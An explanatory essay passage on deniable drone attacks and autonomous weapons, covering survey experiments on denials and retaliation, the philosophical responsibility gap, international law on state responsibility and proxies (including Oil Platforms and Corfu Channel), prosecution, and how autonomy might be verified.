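Some scholars see doubt as useful to both sides. After the 2019 attack on Saudi oil facilities, the political scientist Austin Carson observed that Saudi Arabia and the United States both considered it part of an Iranian campaign of coercion, but Iran had not claimed it and the evidence was not conclusive. Pischedda and Cheon write in *The Limits of Plausible Deniability in Ukraine and Beyond* that Carson argued a tough military response would therefore have looked "illegitimate" and put allies' support at risk. The doubt helped Iran, but it also gave the Saudi and US governments, which may not have wanted a war, a reason not to start one.

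Good Authority applied Carson's argument to a drone attack off Oman in July 2021 that killed two men on the *Mercer Street*, an Israeli-managed tanker. The G7 governments blamed Iran, and the US military identified the drone as an Iranian Shahed-136. Iranian territory was about 400 miles away, but the Houthis had drones of the same type in Yemen, about 900 miles away and within the drone's maximum documented range. That left a little doubt, which both sides could use to de-escalate.

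Denials can limit escalation even when few people believe them. The historians Rory Cormac and Richard Aldrich call such cases "implausible deniability". A victim may find it easier to ignore an attack that the attacker has not claimed. *Can you have it both ways?* (Pischedda, Cheon and Moller, 2024) examines the idea that the target of an unclaimed attack often knows who did it while other countries remain unsure. An attacker would want this combination because the victim understands the threat while its allies hesitate to help.

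Doubt about the attacker could limit escalation in one crisis while weakening deterrence of the next attack. *Tacit Coercion and Its Dilemmas* (Troitskiy, 2026) describes deniable attacks, such as Russia's sabotage of undersea cables in the Baltic, as a way to make a government adjust its behaviour discreetly. If it does, the government avoids a confrontation, but the attacker gets what it wanted and has reason to try again.

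It is also hard to know how much of the restraint in 2019 came from doubt, because Saudi Arabia had good reason to fear another attack on its oil industry. Doubt does not reliably prevent war either. Pischedda and Cheon point to the sinking of the USS *Maine* in Cuba in 1898, which became a rallying cry for war with Spain although it was unclear whether Spain was responsible.

### Do denials reduce the demand for retaliation?

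Researchers have tested this with survey experiments that describe the same attack to everyone and vary only what the attacker says about it. In May 2022, Pischedda and Cheon asked 854 US residents to imagine a major explosion at a NATO base in Poland that was sending weapons to Ukraine. Everyone read that Vladimir Putin had warned of "unpredictable consequences" and that intelligence agencies and independent analysts thought Russia was probably responsible but had not ruled out an accident. Some participants, chosen at random, then read that Russia claimed responsibility, while others read that it denied it.

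Participants who read the denial were less willing to meet Russia's demand to stop the weapons. Pischedda and Cheon suggest that a denied attack may seem to carry little risk for the attacker, and that an attacker who lies may not keep a promise to stop. The denial made no statistically significant difference to support for bombing a Russian base in Ukraine or for going to war with Russian forces there, so on this evidence denying responsibility reduces an attacker's leverage without protecting it from retaliation.

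The second finding is weaker than it may sound. If about half the sample read each version and answered yes or no, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be nearly seven percentage points, so the survey could have missed a modest effect. Both options also meant fighting a nuclear power, which many people may reject whatever Russia says. And the participants were Americans reading about a hypothetical explosion in Poland, with no casualties of their own, no access to secret intelligence and no responsibility for the decision.

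Bloch and McManus (2024) got a different result in *Denying the Obvious*. Their participants, also Americans, read that warships had sunk two US oil tankers in the Persian Gulf. In the main experiment, the 954 participants also read that observers said the ships looked Iranian. An Iranian denial lowered support for escalation by nearly 14 points on a 100-point scale. Doubt about who was responsible explained about a third of the drop, and less concern for America's reputation explained about a fifth.

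They then repeated the experiment with much stronger evidence, including satellite images and intelligence that Iran's leaders had ordered the attack. The effect shrank to less than a quarter of its earlier size and was not statistically significant. The two studies could therefore disagree partly because the strength of the evidence differed, and partly because the attacker was Russia in one and Iran in the other. The result also suggests that publishing good evidence makes a denial less effective, which is a reason for governments to declassify more of what they know.

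Neither study involved drones. The closest recent evidence comes from *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (2026), for which Sukin and Hedgecock surveyed 735 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets read about a cyberattack or an armed attack that caused casualties among American soldiers and Somali civilians. Depending on the version, the attacker was the Iranian army, insurgents sponsored by Iran or insurgents with no named sponsor. Sukin and Hedgecock concluded that deniability makes escalation more likely but less intense.

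Their result for likelihood comes largely from the cyberattacks. About 41% of cadets escalated after a cyberattack, compared with 5% after an armed attack. The scoring explains some of that gap, because answering a cyberattack with force counted as escalation, while cadets responding to an armed attack had fewer ways to escalate. The cadets' instructions listed drone strikes as an example of armed conflict, so the armed attacks are the better guide to drone attacks. When Iranian-sponsored insurgents carried out an armed attack, 9% of cadets escalated, 48% responded in kind and 43% chose a milder response.

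Using a proxy also protected the sponsor. Across both kinds of attack, 27% of cadets wanted an armed strike on Iran when its own army was responsible, compared with 7% when the attackers were insurgents with known ties to Iran. The experiment varied who attacked and how, but did not directly test the effect of a denial. In practice, governments sometimes retaliate against the sponsor. In January 2020, the United States killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani after a series of attacks on American forces by Iranian-backed militias.

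### Misread signals and accidents

A conflict can also escalate when everyone knows whose drone it was. In *Armed UAVs in conflict escalation and inter-State crisis*, a 2018 study for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, Woodhams and Borrie distinguish accidental from inadvertent escalation. Accidental escalation results from an event nobody planned, such as a drone straying over a border. Inadvertent escalation occurs when a state acts on purpose but doesn't realise how seriously its opponent will take it. The study mainly concerns remotely piloted drones.

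Drone accidents are fairly common. More than 400 large US military drones crashed between 2001 and 2016. In December 2017 an unarmed Indian drone crossed into territory that China claims, and China protested that India had "invaded" its airspace. India said it had lost control of the drone after a technical failure, and the two governments settled the matter diplomatically.

Drones make inadvertent escalation more likely because losing one seems minor to the state that sends it. Woodhams and Borrie cite a study in which American military policymakers regarded losing an armed drone as less serious than losing a crewed aircraft. A war game run by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, likewise found states more willing to send armed drones on missions they considered too risky for pilots. But the policymakers in the study were much less sure that they would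 treat a foreign drone entering their own airspace differently from a crewed plane. A government may therefore send a drone as a mild signal and provoke the response it would have expected if it had sent a bomber.

Doubt about the attacker makes such misunderstandings worse. Woodhams and Borrie warn that in wars with many armed groups, a victim may blame a party that had nothing to do with the strike. They also foresee states escalating deliberately and then claiming "error or malfunction".

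In a 2021 CNAS report on artificial intelligence and international stability, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 US–Soviet agreement that set rules for warships and aircraft meeting at sea. They also suggested marking autonomous vehicles and keeping them out of certain areas. These measures could help two navies that both want to avoid an accidental clash. They would do less about deniable attacks, since a state that intends to deny an attack has no reason to mark the drone.

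## Who answers for an attack when the weapon chose the target?

Suppose a week after the port attack, a foreign navy admits the drone was its own. Its officers had released an autonomous weapon to look for warships, and the weapon picked the fuel tank. Everyone now knows who launched it, but it is less clear who is to blame for the deaths of the two dockworkers. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for the alleged situation in which an autonomous weapon causes wrongful harm and it would be unfair to hold any human responsible.

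A responsibility gap is different from a failure of attribution, though the two are easy to confuse. Whoever sent drones to Abqaiq in 2019 chose the targets and is to blame for the damage, even if no one can prove who it was. In the navy's case, there is full proof of who sent the weapon, but it is unclear who, if anyone, is to blame. Attribution can fail with any kind of drone, but a responsibility gap could arise only with weapons that select their own targets.

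### The argument for a gap

Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), which is about learning machines in general. He started from the common view that people answer for what a machine does only if they can foresee and control its behaviour. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory changes how it behaves, so at some point neither the manufacturer nor the operator can foresee what it will do. They are then not responsible for some of what it does, and neither is the machine, so nobody is. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or live with the gap.

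Robert Sparrow applied the argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He added the premise that an army can fight justly only if someone answers for the deaths it causes. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that, for military reasons of its own, deliberately bombs enemy soldiers trying to surrender, and asked who is responsible for the war crime.

If the programmers were careless, they are to blame. But if they warned the military that the system sometimes attacks the wrong people, the military took the risk. A system that learns and chooses will also do things its programmers neither intended nor foresaw. Sparrow thought blaming them for those actions would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do.

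An officer who orders an artillery barrage answers for shells that land in the wrong place. Sparrow objected to holding commanders responsible for autonomous weapons in the same way, because shells don't choose their targets. The more a weapon decides for itself, the less the officer's orders determine who dies, and the less fair it is to blame the officer.

The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argued that responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, and that a machine that cannot suffer cannot be meaningfully punished. He compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, whom their officers cannot fully control but who are too young to bear full responsibility, and concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

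### Is the gap real?

The answer depends largely on what "choose" means. The aircraft in Sparrow's example acts for reasons, but a weapon that explodes when its sensor detects a ship-like shape does not. That weapon is still autonomous by the Red Cross's definition, as is a landmine, and hardly anyone thinks a landmine relieves the person who laid it of blame. For weapons like these, only Matthias's point about prediction is very persuasive.

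A commander doesn't have to foresee a particular death to be responsible for it. Someone who fires a rifle over a wall into a busy street is responsible for whoever the bullet hits, even without knowing who that will be. Releasing an unpredictable weapon into a crowded harbour seems much the same.

This reply works less well when an officer tested the weapon thoroughly and confined it to the open sea, but it malfunctioned anyway. Perhaps nobody has to be at fault in that case. Investigators sometimes conclude that a fatal crash of a well-maintained aircraft was no one's fault. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) that the crucial question is whether such weapons distribute the risks of war fairly, which depends partly on how governments regulate their design.

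In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens also proposed that a person of high enough rank could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does. An officer whose career depended on what the weapon did would probably be more careful with it. It is less clear that agreeing in advance could make the officer morally guilty of a death they could not have foreseen. An army might also pick a scapegoat to take the responsibility.

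Victims may care more about compensation than guilt, and they can seek it from the state. Rebecca Crootof's *War Torts* (2016) proposes that states should pay for serious violations of the laws of war by their autonomous weapons, even if no individual intended them. It is unclear whether states must already do so. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports a dispute over whether an army can break the ban on attacking civilians by accident, or only by attacking them deliberately. If only deliberate attacks count, the navy may have broken no rule by hitting the fuel tank, and so may owe nothing under the laws of war.

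### When does a state answer for a proxy?

State responsibility is the area of international law that covers when an act counts as the act of a state and what the state then owes. Its main text is a set of articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. A state is responsible for the acts of its own forces even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions, so the navy's government could not avoid responsibility by blaming a junior officer. Blaming the software would probably fail too, though Bo and colleagues note that the law doesn't specify what kind of human conduct must lie behind the act.

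An armed group's acts usually count as a state's only if the group acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the acts as its own. The control test is demanding. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice, the UN court that settles disputes between states, accepted that the United States had largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organised the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. But it did not hold the United States responsible for the contras' violations of the laws of war, because it did not find enough evidence that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which those violations took place. *Determining U.S. Responsibility for Contra Operations Under International Law* questions this conclusion.

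In the *Tadić* case in 1999, the appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test for organised armed groups, called "overall control". A state meets this test if it equips or finances a group and helps with the general planning of its military activity. The International Court of Justice declined to adopt this test for state responsibility in its 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia.

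Under the effective control test, a state that supplies the drones and trains the crews but lets them choose the targets will probably not be responsible for the strike, even if investigators trace every part back to it. The state is still responsible for its own acts. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that arming rebels can be an unlawful use of force or intervention, but that it is not an "armed attack", the kind of act that entitles a victim to use force in self-defence.

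Autonomous weapons might make a sponsor's control easier to prove. If the sponsor loads the target profile and a militia only releases the weapon, the sponsor has made much of the decision about what to hit. This is an inference from the control test, and no court has ruled on it.

### *Oil Platforms*: evidence that was only suggestive

A state that attacks with its own forces can avoid responsibility if the victim cannot prove who attacked. On 16 October 1987, during the Iran–Iraq war, a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the US flag, and injured six of the crew. The United States blamed Iran and attacked two Iranian oil platforms three days later. Iran eventually sued, and in *Oil Platforms* the International Court of Justice (2003) had to decide whether the United States had acted in self-defence.

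The American lawyers had satellite pictures of alleged Iranian launch sites, a statement from a Kuwaiti officer who had seen a missile fly overhead, and an expert's statement about fragments from other attacks, but no fragments of the missile that hit the tanker. The judges found the pictures too unclear. The officer had not seen the launch, made his statement ten years after the attack, and signed an Arabic version that left out the missile's bearing. The judges called the evidence from other missiles "suggestive, but no more". An Iranian threat three months earlier did not prove that Iran had carried out this attack. The judges also warned that numerous reports of a fact may all derive from one source.

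Iran suggested that Iraq had fired the missile. The Court did not have to decide which of them had fired it, because the United States had the burden of proof and had not met it.

The evidence was better for a second incident, in April 1988, when the warship USS *Samuel B. Roberts* struck a mine and US forces attacked more platforms in response. Searchers had found mines nearby whose serial numbers matched those of Iranian mines, including some found aboard the Iranian ship *Iran Ajr*. The Court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", because both Iran and Iraq had been laying mines. It rejected the American plea of self-defence, but dismissed Iran's claim for compensation on other grounds. Bulgaria has a similar problem establishing who laid mines in the Black Sea.

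A sea mine, like a landmine, counts as a simple autonomous weapon, so the judgment is relevant to more than missiles. One passage could even help states that use such weapons. The judges reasoned that even if Iran fired the missile that hit the *Sea Isle City*, it did so from more than 100 kilometres away and could not have aimed at that ship, only at some target in Kuwaiti waters. They counted this against the claim that Iran had attacked the United States. A state that releases a weapon with a loose target profile could make the same argument about whatever the weapon hits.

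Rosalyn Higgins, a judge of the International Court of Justice, voted for the outcome but objected that the Court had never identified the standard of proof it was applying. *Consistency in the ICJ’s Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022) distinguishes three standards in the Court's case law. A government preparing a case about a drone attack therefore can't be sure how much evidence will be enough.

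### Could anyone be prosecuted?

A state that loses in court may owe reparations, but nobody goes to prison. To convict someone, a prosecutor has to show that a particular person committed a crime with a guilty state of mind. Bo and colleagues find this fairly straightforward if someone programs an autonomous weapon to attack civilians, or launches it knowing it is practically certain to hit them.

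Knowingly taking a risk, or recklessness, is harder to classify. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions makes it a war crime to attack civilians "wilfully", which the Red Cross and international tribunals take to include recklessness. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, requires "intent and knowledge", and many scholars think that excludes recklessness. So an officer who knows that a weapon may mistake a ferry for a warship, and releases it anyway, might be guilty under the Protocol but not under the Statute if it kills passengers. Neither treaty makes carelessness in an attack a war crime, although some national laws do. If nobody could have foreseen the harm, nobody can be convicted.

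Under the doctrine of command responsibility, superiors are guilty if they knew or should have known that their subordinates were committing war crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. Some lawyers hope this will close the gap in responsibility, because "should have known" is easier to prove than intent. But the doctrine applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. A weapon has no intentions and a court cannot punish it, so on the stricter reading the commander had no crime to prevent. The doctrine still applies if a human operator misused the weapon.

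Developers are even harder to convict. Many people at different companies may have worked on the software, perhaps before the war began. The Rome Statute also covers people who assist a crime only if they act "for the purpose of facilitating" it.

All these cases depend on reconstructing what happened. With machine learning, investigators may see a system's inputs and outputs without being able to tell why it picked a target. But an autonomous weapon can keep detailed logs, and Britain has argued that these might improve accountability. Whether they do depends on who can read them. States mostly investigate their own forces, without universal guidelines, and outsiders depend on their cooperation unless the UN Security Council compels it. Critics already accuse militaries of too readily calling harmful strikes regrettable accidents, and complicated software would make that excuse harder to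 check. Bo and colleagues therefore stress routine administrative and safety investigations, which can uncover failures in an organisation even when no individual has committed a crime.

### Did a human choose the target?

A court can't apply any of this to an autonomous weapon until someone establishes that the weapon was acting autonomously. The best-known alleged case comes from Libya. In March 2021 a UN expert panel monitoring the arms embargo reported on the previous year's fighting there, during which forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar were retreating. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, quotes the panel as saying that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone "hunted down and remotely engaged" these troops. The panel's own sentence less definitely attributes the attacks to combat drones "or" to lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2. The panel added that the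 autonomous systems could attack without a data link to an operator.

The passage describes what the weapons could do and places them in the fighting. It does not show that any particular Kargu-2 selected its own target, or identify anyone killed by one, so it does not establish that this was the first time a machine had killed a person autonomously, as some news reports concluded. Ismail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence industry agency, denied that anyone had used the Kargu-2 in this way but acknowledged that Turkish platforms could field the technology. Turkey had an obvious interest in denying it, but the panel published no flight data or software that would settle the matter.

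People disagree about how common such attacks are. Blanchard, in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, writes that these weapons cause daily casualties in Ukraine. Activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say the weapons are used in "some select instances".

Inspectors can look for the centrifuges that enrich uranium, but autonomy is harder to find because it is mostly software, and may be just a setting on a remotely piloted drone. Kallenborn therefore proposes checking weapons during or after their use. Sensors might show drones reacting faster than any human could, or hundreds of them adapting together when something changes. Investigators could take apart recovered drones, and intelligence agencies might intercept orders to use autonomous targeting.

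Kallenborn considers it strong evidence of autonomy if a recovered drone has no means of receiving remote commands. But a drone programmed to fly to fixed coordinates may have no receiver either, so investigators would also have to rule that out. He treats the absence of an AI chip as strong evidence against autonomy. That seems right for drones that recognise targets by camera, but a weapon that homes in on any radar signal can be autonomous without an AI chip. He also warns that military drones may self-destruct or encrypt their data, and that investigators rarely have known copies of the drones' software for comparison.

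### Which remedies would work against a denial?

Many proposed remedies involve keeping records. States could log who approved a weapon, who set its target profile and what those people knew about its limits, and could build a recorder into the weapon. Bo and colleagues go further and argue that states should not deploy an autonomous weapon if it would prevent them from tracing unlawful conduct to people.

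Governments have not decided whether any of this will become a legal duty. In 2019 they agreed on guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons. On 21 November 2026, at a UN conference in Geneva, they agreed to start developing international rules (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026). Experts have two years to draw up a text, but the conference did not decide whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. ABC News points out that any country can block a deal because the talks run by consensus. Blanchard, writing before the decision, argued that political declarations or guidance on existing law could still influence how states behave. Record-keeping may be one of the easier points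 to agree on, since the United States and Britain have both said that autonomous systems could help investigations.

Records would be most useful against a state that admits launching a weapon but says it malfunctioned. Investigators could check the navy's logs to see whether its officers really confined the weapon to the open sea. A state that denies involvement could not hand over the log without admitting the weapon was its own, so requiring states to keep logs would achieve little in that case unless investigators recovered a readable copy from the wreckage.

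Evidence from sources other than the attacker is more promising. If manufacturers and distributors had to number parts and keep sales records, missing records would stop fewer attempts to trace a weapon's parts.

A state can also be legally responsible for what it allowed. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because it must have known about the minefield and had given no warning. The judges also allowed victims to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence when another state exclusively controls the territory where the proof lies. By the same reasoning, a government that knowingly let a militia launch drones from its soil could owe compensation even if nobody identified the crew, though investigators would still have to find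 the launch site.
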